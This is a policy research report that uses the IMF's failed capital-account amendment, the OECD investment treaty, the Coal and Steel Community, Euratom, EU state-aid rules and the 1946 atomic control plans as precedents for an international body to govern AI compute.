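On 2 July 1997 the Bank of Thailand stopped defending the baht. According to the IMF's *Boats Against the Current*, a chapter of the same official history, IMF officials were in the office of the Philippine central bank's governor when they heard the news. The Philippines let its currency float on 11 July. On 18 July the Executive Board heard an account of these events and discussed the amendment at the same meeting.

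On 21 September, the ministers nonetheless announced in the IMF's *Liberalization of Capital Movements under an Amendment of the Articles* (1997) that it was "time to add a new chapter to the Bretton Woods agreement", the 1944 agreement that created the IMF. They asked the Board to finish an amendment that would add the new purpose and extend the IMF's jurisdiction "as needed". They cited the turmoil in the markets as a reason to liberalise carefully rather than to wait.

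The crisis then spread to Indonesia and South Korea, and both needed IMF loans before the end of the year. In March 1998 the IMF's managing director, Michel Camdessus, was still arguing for the amendment. In *Capital Account Liberalization and the Role of the Fund* (Camdessus, 1998) he blamed the crisis on fixed exchange rates, weak bank supervision and reforms carried out in the wrong order. He thought Korea was in trouble partly because it had opened too little. Foreigners could not freely buy Korean companies' shares and bonds, so the big conglomerates depended on borrowing through banks. Most participants at the seminar where he spoke accepted the new purpose but were much less willing to give the IMF jurisdiction similar to what it had over current payments.

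On 2 April Camdessus asked the Board to agree in principle that members could not restrict capital movements without the IMF's approval. The directors took no formal vote, but so many spoke against the rule that he had to shelve it. Two weeks later the Interim Committee endorsed a version that changed only the IMF's purposes, and noted that changes to the operational articles would have to follow.

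No such changes followed. An unnamed IMF official said in September that the IMF still wanted to open capital accounts (Aslam, 1998, *IMF Holds Its Course on Capital Convertibility*), but the Interim Committee did not mention the amendment in its October communiqué. The directors last discussed an amendment in July 1999, at a seminar that reached no conclusion. The IMF's lawyers circulated another paper that September, but the Board never took it up. The new purpose never went to the governors for a vote either, although few people opposed it.

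### Three explanations for the failure

The Asian crisis is the most obvious explanation for the failure of the IMF's attempt to gain jurisdiction over capital flows. If it was decisive, the Board would otherwise have approved roughly what the ministers asked for in Hong Kong, including jurisdiction, some time in 1998. The timing fits fairly well, since enthusiasm peaked in September 1997 and faded as the crisis spread. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concludes that the crisis fundamentally changed the debate, because policymakers who had stressed the benefits of open capital accounts began to think about the risks.

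But two facts don't fit this explanation. The ministers gave the amendment their strongest endorsement after the baht and the peso had already fallen. And four months before the baht fell, Kiekens had already raised the objection that eventually defeated IMF jurisdiction, which was that the IMF should not judge which controls a country needs.

A second possibility is that the amendment never had enough support. If so, even in a calm year the directors would have had to narrow it until members with 85% of the votes could accept it, or national parliaments would have failed to ratify it. The directors had begun to narrow it by excluding direct investment. Most industrial countries favoured giving the IMF some authority, but many developing countries thought they might need capital controls to protect their currencies, and the promise of a long transition did not fully reassure them.

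The evidence on American support for the IMF's expanded role is mixed. During the crisis, the deputy treasury secretary, Lawrence Summers, publicly supported "speedy codification" of that role (*Deputy Secretary Summers Remarks Before the International Monetary Fund*). The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors and criticises the IMF, said the United States and Britain led the governments that wanted faster liberalisation (*UK pushing controversial new IMF powers*, 1998). Breen's *The IMF, Financial Regulation, and Capital Controls* describes the American position as ambivalent and says the government withdrew its support after the crisis. The political scientist Rawi Abdelal, whose book *Capital Rules* covers the episode, interviewed senior American officials and concluded that Lissakers had mainly been expressing her own views in 1995.

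These accounts are compatible if the Treasury liked the amendment but was unwilling to give up much for it. The Treasury needed Congress to approve money for the IMF, which in February 1998 asked its members to enlarge its main account by 45%. An earlier request had failed in 1997 because of a dispute over abortion, according to the Heritage Foundation's *IMF Reform?*. Some influential members of Congress were reluctant to give the IMF more authority while it was asking for more money, and the Treasury probably cared more about the money than the amendment.

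Abdelal also argues that private finance gave the amendment little support. Lenders had some reason to be wary, because one option in Holder's outline would have protected a country from its creditors' claims while it carried out an IMF programme.

The third explanation is that economists had never agreed on the evidence. Governments often act on disputed evidence, so the amendment might still have passed without the crisis. But economists' disagreement would then have resurfaced inside the IMF each time a member asked to keep a control, and the next crisis would have put the whole policy in doubt.

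Economists disagreed about whether capital should move freely. John Williamson, who coined the phrase "Washington Consensus" in 1990 for the standard advice to developing countries, left free capital movement off his list. In a 1998 collection of essays, Rudiger Dornbusch argued that capital should move without restriction, Dani Rodrik called that conclusion odd, and Jacques Polak thought the amendment neither necessary nor effective. Seven years later, Takagi and Chelsky still found "little professional consensus".

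The directors excluded direct investment because governments wanted to decide for themselves who could own their companies. The disagreement among economists cannot explain the exclusion, because direct investment was the kind of capital they agreed on most. Fischer said in 1997 that there was no longer any serious controversy about its benefits. The dispute gave opponents of the amendment good arguments, but many of them would have wanted to keep their powers anyway.

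The broad jurisdiction that Camdessus wanted was in trouble before the crisis. Without the crisis, the most likely result was a new line in the IMF's list of purposes and perhaps a weak obligation with many exceptions, but the crisis probably prevented even that.

Even a ratified amendment would have been hard to enforce against some members. In September 1998 Malaysia restricted outflows of capital, which would have required the IMF's approval under the amendment. If the Board had refused and Malaysia had gone ahead, cutting off loans would have had little effect, because Malaysia had repaid its last IMF loan by 1985 and did not need another even at the worst point of the crisis. The IMF would have had to move toward suspending Malaysia's vote or expelling it, a severe response to a control that many other members wanted to remain free to use.

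### The OECD's investment agreement

In 1995 the OECD began negotiating a treaty, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which seemed more likely to succeed than the IMF's attempt. The OECD's members were mostly rich countries with similar policies, and they had abolished exchange controls by the early 1990s. The treaty dealt mainly with direct investment, whose benefits few economists doubted. The negotiators expected to finish in two years.

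The fullest account of the OECD's proposed investment treaty is *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (Henderson, 1999). Henderson, a former head of the OECD's economics department, favoured freer investment. The treaty would have required governments to treat foreign investors no worse than domestic ones at every stage, including when they applied to invest. It would have covered everything a government did not list as an exception. Governments could not have added or restored exceptions later, and would have had to shorten their lists over time. Foreign investors could have brought claims against governments under the treaty's own dispute procedures.

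The members soon disagreed over the treaty. The United States wanted to limit the screening of investments and the exceptions for film and other cultural industries. The European governments wanted to limit American sanctions laws that applied to companies outside the United States, and to ensure that the treaty bound individual American states. Neither side got much of what it wanted. Governments also began to worry that they would lose control over how fast they opened their economies, and their lists of exceptions grew. As the draft got weaker, business groups lost interest in it.

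In August 1997 someone leaked the draft treaty, and campaigners put it on the internet and attacked it as a threat to democracy and the environment. When an Australian parliamentary committee asked for comments on the treaty in March 1998, it received 792 submissions in about six weeks, and most of them were critical.

In April 1998 ministers paused the talks for six months. The negotiators' report to that meeting, the OECD's *Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (1998), shows that much was still unsettled after three years, including exceptions for national security, culture and subsidies. On 14 October the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, withdrew France from the talks because he thought the agreement threatened state sovereignty. He proposed starting again at the WTO, where developing countries would have a say. The OECD announced on 3 December that the negotiations had ended.

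Henderson thinks disagreements among governments probably did more damage than the campaign. He considered many of the campaigners' arguments worthless, so he may underestimate the campaign's effect. Neumayer (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, also finds that many critics misunderstood the treaty, but says they played an important part in its defeat. Henderson does not name the Asian crisis as a cause, though it was happening at the same time.

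The OECD's failure therefore makes it harder to blame the IMF's failure on the crisis. The OECD's members were a small group of similar countries with a long record of opening their markets, yet they could not agree to bind themselves more tightly. The comparison has limits, because the OECD treaty was more ambitious than the IMF amendment. It had no general transition period like the IMF's, and it would have let investors bring their own claims.

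### The older OECD code

The OECD already had a binding instrument on capital, the Code of Liberalisation of Capital Movements, which dates from 1961 and is still in force. Members commit to removing restrictions on listed kinds of transaction, but each can enter reservations for those it is not ready to free. The code is not a treaty that parliaments must ratify, and foreign investors cannot use it to bring a claim against a government. OECD members add new obligations only by unanimous agreement. Henderson notes that most politicians and voters did not know the code existed.

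The code has probably survived because it requires little of governments at a time. Governments mostly removed restrictions when it suited them and then made the change binding. The code keeps them from reimposing those restrictions, but the OECD cannot use it to impose a new duty on a member that objects. The negotiators of the 1990s gave up this gradual, voluntary approach when they tried to settle everything in one treaty and make exceptions hard to keep.

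South Korea's entry to the OECD in 1996 shows a danger in letting members choose their exceptions. Korea kept a number of reservations, particularly on long-term capital inflows, while its weak and poorly regulated financial institutions built up large short-term debts abroad. In late 1997 foreign lenders stopped renewing their loans. The code did not force Korea to open to short-term borrowing before long-term inflows, but the reservations allowed it to. An exception in an AI agreement, such as an exemption for small data centres, could also move activity to a more dangerous place.

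### The IMF's advice since 2012

Breen quotes Olivier Blanchard, the IMF's chief economist from 2008 to 2015, as saying that capital controls became a taboo subject inside the IMF after the amendment failed. The 2008 financial crisis forced the IMF to return to the subject, because money was pouring from rich countries into emerging markets. The IMF reviewed its mandate in 2010, but its largest members could not agree on how to manage capital flows, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Rethinking the IMF's capital account mandate* (2010).

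In 2012 the IMF instead adopted an "institutional view", a common policy for its advice. Under this policy, liberalising capital flows does not suit every country at every stage, and controls are sometimes justified. Project Syndicate's *The IMF's Half Step* points out that the IMF still saw liberalisation as the eventual goal. In 2022 the IMF revised the policy to also accept that a country with risky foreign debts could limit inflows before a surge began.

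No member has to follow this advice, and Breen thinks researchers still don't know whether the policy has changed what governments do. But the policy has been easier to revise than a treaty. The IMF went from opposing most controls to accepting some of them in advance, and no parliament had to ratify the change.

The IMF could also influence capital policy in the 1990s without formal authority over it. Takagi and Chelsky found no case in their sample where the IMF formally required a borrower to open its capital account, and they concluded that governments mostly opened them for their own reasons. But Breen describes how the IMF pressed Russia in 1997 to remove restrictions in return for financial support. The Russian central bank objected to removing them, and the country's financial system crashed the next year.

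Both accounts could be right. Takagi and Chelsky counted only formal loan conditions, and for Russia in the 1990s they relied on staff reports rather than the IMF's confidential files. Pressure during a negotiation might not appear in those reports. Either way, this kind of influence works only on a government that needs a loan.

### How far the lesson carries over to AI

A crisis may have quite a different effect on AI agreements. The Asian crisis made governments want to keep their capital controls while the IMF was asking them to give some up. A serious AI accident would probably make governments want more control over AI, which could help a body meant to restrain it. But they might prefer to act alone, as the United States did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The events of 1997 and 1998 are therefore weak evidence that a shock would defeat an AI agreement.

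A failed attempt to create an international AI authority would also do more harm than the IMF and OECD failures did. When those efforts collapsed, countries could still open their markets by themselves, and many did because they expected to benefit. A state that restrains its AI companies by itself may fall behind its rivals. An AI body therefore could not easily gain members as Article VIII did in the 1990s, when countries that already followed the rule signed up, because hardly any country limits the size of training runs today.

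Governments' reluctance to let outsiders judge their exceptions would apply to AI too, and would probably be stronger. The IMF has long deferred to its members on national security. Under a procedure from 1952, a member that restricts current payments for security reasons notifies the IMF, and the restriction counts as approved unless the Board objects within 30 days. The official history lists five such cases from the 1990s, including sanctions on Libya and Sudan, and the Board objected to none of them. The United Nations backed most of these sanctions, so the Board had little reason to object. But a similar clause in an AI treaty would be a large loophole, because a government could describe almost any frontier project as a matter of national security.

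The IMF's old power to request capital controls is a closer model for AI than the failed amendment, because it requires a state to hold capital back. The power depends on the state needing the IMF's money. An AI body that controlled a large supply of chips would have similar leverage over chip importers, but much less over the United States, which is in roughly the position Malaysia was in when it ignored the IMF's advice in 1998.

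## European bodies with power over investment: coal, steel and nuclear energy

States have sometimes given an international body the kind of binding power over investment that IMF members refused to give the Fund in 1998. In April 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty that put their coal and steel industries under a common executive, the High Authority. The resulting European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952 and lasted fifty years. One proposal for shared AI compute borrows the Community's decision rules, so how those rules worked in a crisis is relevant here.

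### What the High Authority could order

The six governments chose the High Authority's members by agreement, but the members were independent of them and decided by majority vote. The High Authority's decisions were "binding in all their details", according to the treaty text published by CVCE (1997), an online archive on European integration. A decision addressed to a company bound it on delivery, with no national law needed. The company could appeal to the Community's court within a month, but had to obey in the meantime unless the judges suspended the order. The judges could check whether the High Authority had stayed within its powers, but normally could not overrule its assessment of economic conditions.

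Some powers also needed the consent of the Council, where each government had one minister:

| Power | Consent needed from the Council | Maximum penalty for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on coal and steel output | None up to 1% of average value; two-thirds above that | Surcharge of 5% for each quarter of delay |
| Demand for information, including investment plans | None | 1% of annual turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day of delay |
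| Ban on outside finance for a project that relied on forbidden subsidies | None | The sum wrongly spent on the project |
| Production quotas in a "manifest crisis" | A majority that included a large producer | The value of the excess output |
| Sharing out supplies in a serious shortage | Unanimity, but the High Authority decided if the ministers could not agree | Twice the value of the goods withheld or diverted |

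The High Authority therefore passed all three tests of binding authority. It could act against a member's wishes, it could give orders to companies, and the treaty fixed the range of penalties in advance. The levy also gave it an income that no single government could cut off. For comparison, a 1% charge on what the four biggest American spenders on AI plan to invest in 2026 would raise over $7 billion.

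Article 54 of the treaty let the High Authority require companies to submit their investment plans before they started building. The High Authority could publish an opinion on each plan, but these opinions were normally not binding. If it found that a project depended on subsidies or protection that the treaty prohibited, however, its adverse opinion became a binding decision, and the company could pay for the project only out of its own funds.

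Suppose a steelmaker planned a $100 million mill, with $40 million from its profits and $60 million from bank loans, and counted on a forbidden subsidy to run it. If the High Authority issued an adverse opinion, the steelmaker could spend its own $40 million but not the loans. If it spent the $60 million anyway, the High Authority could fine it up to that amount.

The High Authority could not block a new steel mill just because Europe already had too many. A company could build whatever it could finance, as long as it needed no forbidden subsidy. According to Hansard (1967), the minister of power knew of no control over the nationalised steel industry's investment that Britain would have to give up if it joined the Community. After Britain joined, another minister told Parliament that British Steel had to report its expansion plans but could approve them without the Community's agreement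 (Hansard, 1975).

The treaty also prohibited companies from agreeing among themselves to restrict investment or technical development. Competition law might similarly prohibit AI companies from agreeing privately to slow down, which is one reason to give such decisions to a public body.

### How much investment the High Authority influenced

From 1955, companies had to notify the High Authority in advance of new plants costing more than $500,000 and replacements costing more than $1 million. In about a year they declared 187 projects worth $696 million, roughly two-thirds of what the coal and steel industries typically invested in a year at the time. The High Authority also surveyed nearly all producers annually. It probably knew more about its industries' plans than any government now knows about AI companies' plans.

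Steelmakers overbuilt despite this knowledge. The European Commission's *Bulletin de la Communauté européenne du charbon et de l'acier* (1967) shows that they used less than 80% of their capacity in 1966 but expected to expand it to 122 million tonnes by 1970. The High Authority forecast a need for 95 million. Much of the surplus came from companies replacing old equipment with modern plants that were also bigger. Each decision made sense for the company, and the High Authority could only advise against it.

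The ban on outside finance seems to have mattered little. In *Usines à Tubes de la Sarre v High Authority* (1957), a tube maker challenged an unfavourable opinion on its investment plans. The European Court of Justice dismissed the challenge as inadmissible because an ordinary opinion was advice that the company could ignore.

Loans gave the High Authority more influence. The coal and steel industries invested $16.5 billion between 1954 and 1966, according to the European Commission, and by mid-1967 the High Authority had lent them $586 million, about 3.6% of that. It had lent another $54 million to create jobs where mines and steelworks were closing. Using the High Authority's archives, Tosolini (2024) found in *Financer les industries à l'échelle communautaire* that it never paid more than 25% of a project's cost. The coal and steel projects it supported must therefore have cost at least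 $2.3 billion, about a seventh of all investment in the period. It could set conditions on those projects, which companies accepted voluntarily.

The lending began with $100 million from the US government in 1954 and eventually reached $24 billion. By 1980 the Community could borrow on better terms than some of its member states, according to *Devenir un émetteur sûr sans être un État souverain* (Tosolini, Tadjeddine and Vincensini, 2026). An AI body with a good credit rating could likewise offer cheap loans to developers who accepted its safety conditions. These loans might appeal to a new company, but would matter less to Alphabet, which can already borrow cheaply.

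### The coal crisis of 1959

In 1958 cheap oil and American coal left European mines with coal they could not sell. Unsold stock at the pits rose from 7 million to 22 million tonnes in a year. After months of urging governments to cut production, the High Authority asked the Council in May 1959 to declare a manifest crisis, which would let the High Authority set production quotas and limit imports.

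Most of the governments thought they had a better option. Germany's economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, preferred a tariff on coal from outside the Community and higher taxes on other fuels, according to Time's *Western Europe*. Italy and Luxembourg wanted to keep buying cheaper American coal. The French thought cutting their output to help Belgium would only move unemployment to France. Belgium, whose mines were in the worst trouble, had no such alternative and threatened to separate its coal market from the Community.

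The ministers voted on the High Authority's plan on 14 May. France, Germany and Italy opposed it and the other three governments supported it, according to Laybourn's report for Le Monde, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan* (1959). Laybourn added that Luxembourg's minister decided only after repeated requests. In a later CVCE summary, all six governments opposed direct intervention, but Laybourn was reporting from Strasbourg the next day and recorded how each one voted.

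The High Authority was one vote short of getting its quotas approved, and that vote had to come from France or Germany. A majority needed four of the six states, including one that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value, and only France and Germany produced that much. If Italy had changed sides instead, the quotas would still have failed, despite having four votes in favour. A tie was enough only when both France and Germany sided with the High Authority.

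Monnet, the High Authority's first president, had wanted it to have wider powers, but the Benelux governments in particular kept important ones for the Council, according to the Historical Archives of the European Union's *Communauté européenne du charbon et de l'acier. Haute Autorité*. In 1959 all three voted for quotas, which were blocked by the Council powers they had insisted on.

Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister who chaired the meeting, said most ministers expected the market to improve soon and did not think a supranational body should restrict the output of individual companies. He denied that the Council was taking away the High Authority's power to set quotas, saying the ministers had only refused permission to use it. He was legally right, but the need for permission meant that the High Authority could use its strongest power only when governments already agreed with it.

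In a shortage, the treaty had the High Authority divide coal or steel among the member states itself if the ministers could not agree unanimously on how to share it. A disagreement like the one that blocked the quotas in 1959 would therefore have left the decision to the High Authority. AI chips are currently scarce, so a body that allocated them could use a similar rule. Its members would have to accept the rule before they knew who would get fewer chips.

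Belgium received more money for its unemployed miners and permission to subsidise coal sales. At the end of 1959 the High Authority also restricted other members' coal sales to Belgium under Article 37, a clause for states facing lasting economic disturbance. German mining interests sued. The European Court of Justice's *Niederrheinische Bergwerks Aktiengesellschaft v High Authority* (1961) describes the clause as an exceptional power to deal with the effects of the treaty's ordinary rules. The clause kept Belgium in the Community but limited the common market for coal that the Community existed to create.

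Laybourn called the vote a crushing defeat for the High Authority, which never obtained quotas for coal. But it kept the powers it could use without consent. A few years later, when Italy and the Netherlands blocked agreement on a steel tariff, its members intervened after meeting for just fifteen minutes, Time reported.

### The steel crisis of 1980

The European Commission took over the High Authority's powers when the High Authority merged into it in 1967. Steel demand fell sharply after 1974. From 1977 the Commission persuaded steelmakers to limit their deliveries voluntarily, but in 1980 demand fell again and companies including Klöckner of Germany would no longer cooperate. In October 1980, despite earlier German reluctance, the Council agreed to declare a manifest crisis. The Commission then set quarterly production quotas, which lasted until mid-1988, and fined steelmakers that exceeded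 them.

The Council had refused to apply the same treaty article to coal, but several things had changed by 1980. Steelmakers were losing money in almost every member state, whereas the coal crisis had been worst in Belgium. Voluntary limits had visibly failed. Many steel companies also wanted quotas because lower output would raise their prices.

The most important difference was probably that governments had run out of good national solutions by 1980. In 1959 each could restrict coal imports by itself, as Jeanneney reminded reporters after the vote. By 1980 members sold so much steel to one another that closing borders would have wrecked the common market. They could go on subsidising their steelmakers, but each subsidy put pressure on the others to match it. Belgium had the least to gain from acting alone in 1959 and was among the governments that wanted quotas, which supports this explanation.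 Two cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

The quotas restored the Commission's standing, because it was now giving orders to some of Europe's largest companies. When they sued, the court mostly supported the Commission. But quotas based on past production also protected inefficient steelworks, so the Commission used its control over subsidies to reduce capacity. Rules adopted in 1981 allowed subsidies only as part of a restructuring plan, and the Commission reported regularly on how it applied them, including in its *Fifth Report on the Application of the Rules for Aids* (1984). In 1983 it made its approval of subsidies conditional on closing about 27 million tonnes of capacity. Because steelmakers now needed public money to survive, control over subsidies gave the Commission an influence over investment that Article 54 alone had not.

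The powers overlapped, for example, at the Bagnoli steelworks near Naples. In May 1979 Italsider gave notice of plans for a rolling mill there that could produce a million tonnes a year, according to a later case at the European Court of Justice. The Commission was at first reluctant to give a favourable opinion. Italsider planned to open the mill in July 1982, when quotas would limit its production anyway. A quota makes a surplus plant much less profitable, although a company can still build one.

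The subsidy rules were less strict in practice than on paper. The treaty banned state subsidies to steel outright, but the Commission could authorise exceptions with the unanimous consent of the Council. It did so for several struggling companies in 1994. Competitors challenged the subsidies in *Association des acieries européennes indépendantes (EISA) v Commission of the European Communities* (1997), but the Court of First Instance let them stand.

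AI companies would have less reason to accept quotas than steelmakers did. In a glut, a steelmaker that produced less could hope for a higher price per tonne. A cloud company with more customers than it can serve loses business if it is forbidden to add chips. If demand for AI collapsed and data centres stood idle, companies might ask for quotas themselves, but there would then be less investment to restrain.

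### Euratom's investment notices and supply contracts

The same six states founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1958. Companies planning a major nuclear investment, such as a reactor or an enrichment plant, must notify the Commission at least three months before they sign the first supply contracts, or before work starts if they do it themselves. The Commission discusses the project with the company and sends its views to the government concerned. These views bind neither the company nor the government, and Euratom has no equivalent of the coal and steel ban on outside finance.

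The European Commission's real leverage over nuclear projects comes from the general rules on subsidies. In a proposal to amend the notification rules, it made clear that they did not exempt a project from the subsidy rules if its public financing distorted competition. For example, before the Commission approved the subsidy for Britain's Hinkley Point C power station in 2014, it obtained changes that reduced the public support by more than £1 billion.

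Euratom's Supply Agency has much stronger powers on paper. It has the first option on nuclear materials produced in the Community and the exclusive right to conclude contracts for supplies from inside or outside it. In principle, no power company can buy uranium without the agency. The treaty's drafters expected uranium to be scarce and wanted every member to have fair access.

The expected shortage did not arrive, and from 1960 the agency let buyers and sellers negotiate their own contracts and submit them for signature, which made its role closer to review than monopoly. Under the treaty, the Council was to confirm or replace the supply rules after seven years. It did neither, so in the 1960s France began to act as if the rules had lapsed. The Court of Justice ruled in 1971 that they were still in force.

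The agency can still refuse a contract. In the 1990s it stopped a German nuclear operator from buying uranium from former Soviet republics because it judged that the operator would depend too heavily on them, and the courts upheld its policy. But for most of its history it has mainly processed deals that others made. A body that rationed AI chips could also end up doing this once chips became plentiful, even if its treaty did not change.

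### State aid control through three crises

The coal and steel treaty expired on 23 July 2002. Governments, industry and the European institutions debated renewing it in the early 1990s but soon decided to let it end on schedule, according to the European Commission's *ECSC financial report 1999* (2001). The EU now has only a supporting role in industrial policy (Dermine and Patrin, *Legal Foundations for a New EU Industrial Policy*, 2024). Its power over subsidies is much stronger and is probably the most effective international control over investment in use today.

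Under the EU treaties, a government that wants to give a company a significant subsidy must usually notify the Commission and wait for approval. If it pays without approval, the Commission can order it to recover the money with interest. In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion from Apple, because it considered the company's low tax bills an illegal subsidy. Ireland fought the order in court alongside Apple, but the Court of Justice upheld it in September 2024, so Ireland had to take the money.

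To approve a subsidy, the Commission has to judge what the company would do without it. For example, it accepted that without the subsidy SSAB would have converted its steelworks at Luleå, Sweden, to cleaner production in 2032 instead of 2029, according to Lexxion's *State Aid for Decarbonisation of Steel Works*. Much of the evidence comes from the company itself, a difficulty the hypothetical Permit Agency would also face.

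In each of three recent crises, governments wanted to spend far more than the normal rules allowed. The Commission responded with temporary rules:

- In December 2008, during the financial crisis, it allowed grants of up to €500,000 per company. It had already issued separate rules for rescuing banks.
- In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, it initially allowed up to €800,000 per company and later let governments buy shares in companies that were running out of money.
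- In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it allowed help with energy costs. A year later it extended the rules to cover investment in clean technology.

Governments could therefore rescue their companies without breaking EU law, but they still had to ask the Commission for approval. The Commission sometimes attached conditions that hurt the companies. The Royal Bank of Scotland had to sell more than 300 branches after its rescue in 2008, and Lufthansa had to give up take-off and landing slots at Frankfurt and Munich in return for €6 billion in aid in 2020.

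However, the Commission approved nearly everything, so these episodes are better evidence that its formal power survived than that it had power in practice. The flexibility also favoured governments with money to spend. Of the €672 billion in aid that the Commission had approved under the Ukraine rules by early 2023, Germany accounted for 53% and France for 24%. Smaller members complained that the temporary rules were undermining the fair competition that the permanent rules were meant to protect.

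One clause in the 2023 rules let a government match a foreign subsidy if a company might otherwise build its factory outside Europe. Germany was the first to use this option for a single company, in January 2024, with €902 million for the Swedish battery maker Northvolt, which had been considering the United States. Northvolt went bankrupt in Sweden the next year. A similar clause would be particularly dangerous in an AI treaty because it would let members exceed a compute limit whenever an outsider did, so the limit would fail just when competition was most intense.

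State aid control covers only public money so, like investment screening, it does not apply to a data centre that a company pays for out of its profits.

### Post-war Europe compared with the United States and China

A defender of national control over AI could reply that Europe in 1951 was a special case. West Germany was still occupied. The Allies limited its steel production, and an international authority decided how much coal and steel it had to export from the Ruhr, its main industrial region. West Germany gave up powers that it did not fully possess, and in return France accepted the same rules. Philip (1951) argued in *European Coal and Steel Community*, a report to the Council of Europe's assembly, that understanding the plan's scope required starting from the circumstances. The United States also backed the project, and the members agreed to share a court.

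The occupation explains the Community's creation better than its survival. The occupation ended in 1955, but the Community used its most intrusive power, setting steel quotas, between 1980 and 1988. Britain, a former occupying power, joined in 1973 and accepted both the quotas and the control of state aid. American money also became less important. German investors provided about 35% of the Community's total borrowing up to 1997, according to Tosolini.

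The court is a more serious problem for anyone copying the European model. Steelmakers paid fines and Ireland collected Apple's taxes because the judges' rulings were final and national authorities carried them out. The United States and China had something similar for trade disputes in the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. But the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and since December 2019 the body has had too few to hear a case.

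China's position today has something in common with West Germany's in 1951. China might accept limits on its own AI industry in exchange for relief from American chip controls, provided that the same limits applied to the United States. The American position is very different from France's. France wanted a say over a stronger neighbour whose industry it feared, and even in 1966 West Germany had twice France's steelmaking capacity. The United States imposes the chip controls and also has most of the compute, so it would be accepting limits on its own lead.

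The European model would be easiest to apply in the EU, where the court it requires already exists and member states are used to obeying it. But little of the world's AI compute is there.

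## International ownership of atomic energy and the deep seabed

The High Authority gave orders to companies that kept their own mines and steelworks. In 1946 the United States went further and proposed that an international body own the dangerous atomic energy plants itself, but the Soviet Union refused. A 1982 UN treaty gave another body its own mining company and the power to license all mining of the deep seabed, but industrial states had those terms rewritten before the treaty took effect.

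### Why the 1946 report preferred ownership to inspection

The American plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, which asked five consultants for a proposal. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the consultants. Historians call their proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants started out looking for a workable inspection system but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would not work.

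Their main reason was political rather than technical. Countries would compete to develop atomic energy. Atomic power and atomic bombs use the same uranium and much the same plants, so a country that had promised to build only power stations could still prepare to make bombs. A government that suspected its neighbour of this would have a strong reason to cheat too. The consultants did not think inspectors could cope with that much rivalry and fear. An inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owners meant to do with the product. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. They would need to know as much as the operators, but few good scientists would want a job policing other people's work. Each search would also cast doubt on a government's good faith in front of its own citizens.

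The consultants' answer was to ban the activity and ignore the motive. If only an international Atomic Development Authority could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The Authority alone would

- mine and refine uranium and thorium
- enrich uranium
- run the reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- do research on atomic explosives.

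Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical work, small research reactors, and power reactors that ran on fuel leased from the Authority. The fuel would be "denatured", meaning mixed with something that made it useless for bombs until a skilled team removed it. Denaturing turned out to work much less well for plutonium than for uranium, so some of the activities on the safe list were more dangerous than the consultants thought. Making the leased fuel would also generate about as much electricity as the licensed reactors, so roughly half of the world's atomic power would have come from an international monopoly.

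The Authority would thus have decided where much of the world's atomic investment went. The consultants wanted it to spread its plants and stockpiles across countries because UN guards could not defend a plant against the host country's army. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have theirs. An AI body that followed this rule would have to build a large part of the world's compute outside the United States, including some in China.

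Scher and colleagues' proposed ban on keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site uses the same principle, because an inspector would only have to find the chips, not work out what they were for. But the consultants relied on a fact about uranium that does not hold for chips. Uranium was the one indispensable raw material and had few other uses in 1946, so a monopoly would have disturbed very little ordinary business.

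### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch kept the Authority but insisted less on ownership, particularly of mines. His larger change was to add punishment, which the consultants had not mentioned. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked governments to fix penalties in advance for five offences, which ranged from possessing a bomb to running a dangerous plant without a licence. He also wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the punishment.

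| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet counter-proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns or leases them | The Authority controls them, in ways that vary by deposit | National |
| Enrichment and plutonium plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns the product | National |
| Existing American bombs | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months |
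| Punishment | Not covered | Fixed in advance, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

Acheson and Lilienthal opposed the penalties. They saw the plan as a warning system that would give other countries about a year to respond after someone seized a plant. Baruch thought they might have less time than that, too little for a debate in the Security Council.

His worry about delay was reasonable, but the clause would hardly have helped. Losing a vote would not have stopped a great power from building bombs. The only penalty that could was war, and other countries could start one without the Council's permission. For this reason, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) judge in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the veto probably had no strategic value. The United States had itself insisted on a veto in the UN Charter a year earlier, because it would not let other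 countries order its forces into action. In private, even delegates who welcomed the speech called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*.

A veto over the Authority's daily work would have mattered more, since a member could have used it to stop an inspection. Mexico proposed treaty wording to rule this out (United Nations, 1946). The Soviet Union was more flexible here than on punishment, and in 1947 it suggested that the control body could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". American negotiators never found out which cases the Soviet Union meant, because they kept arguing about the veto in the Security Council. The drafters of an AI treaty could separate the question of a veto over daily work from that of a veto over punishment, and settle the first before the second.

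### Why the Soviet Union refused

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented his government's plan five days after Baruch's speech. He wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and a system of control afterwards. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let outsiders interfere in a country's internal affairs. He also had reason to fear majority votes, since most members of the commission sided with the United States.

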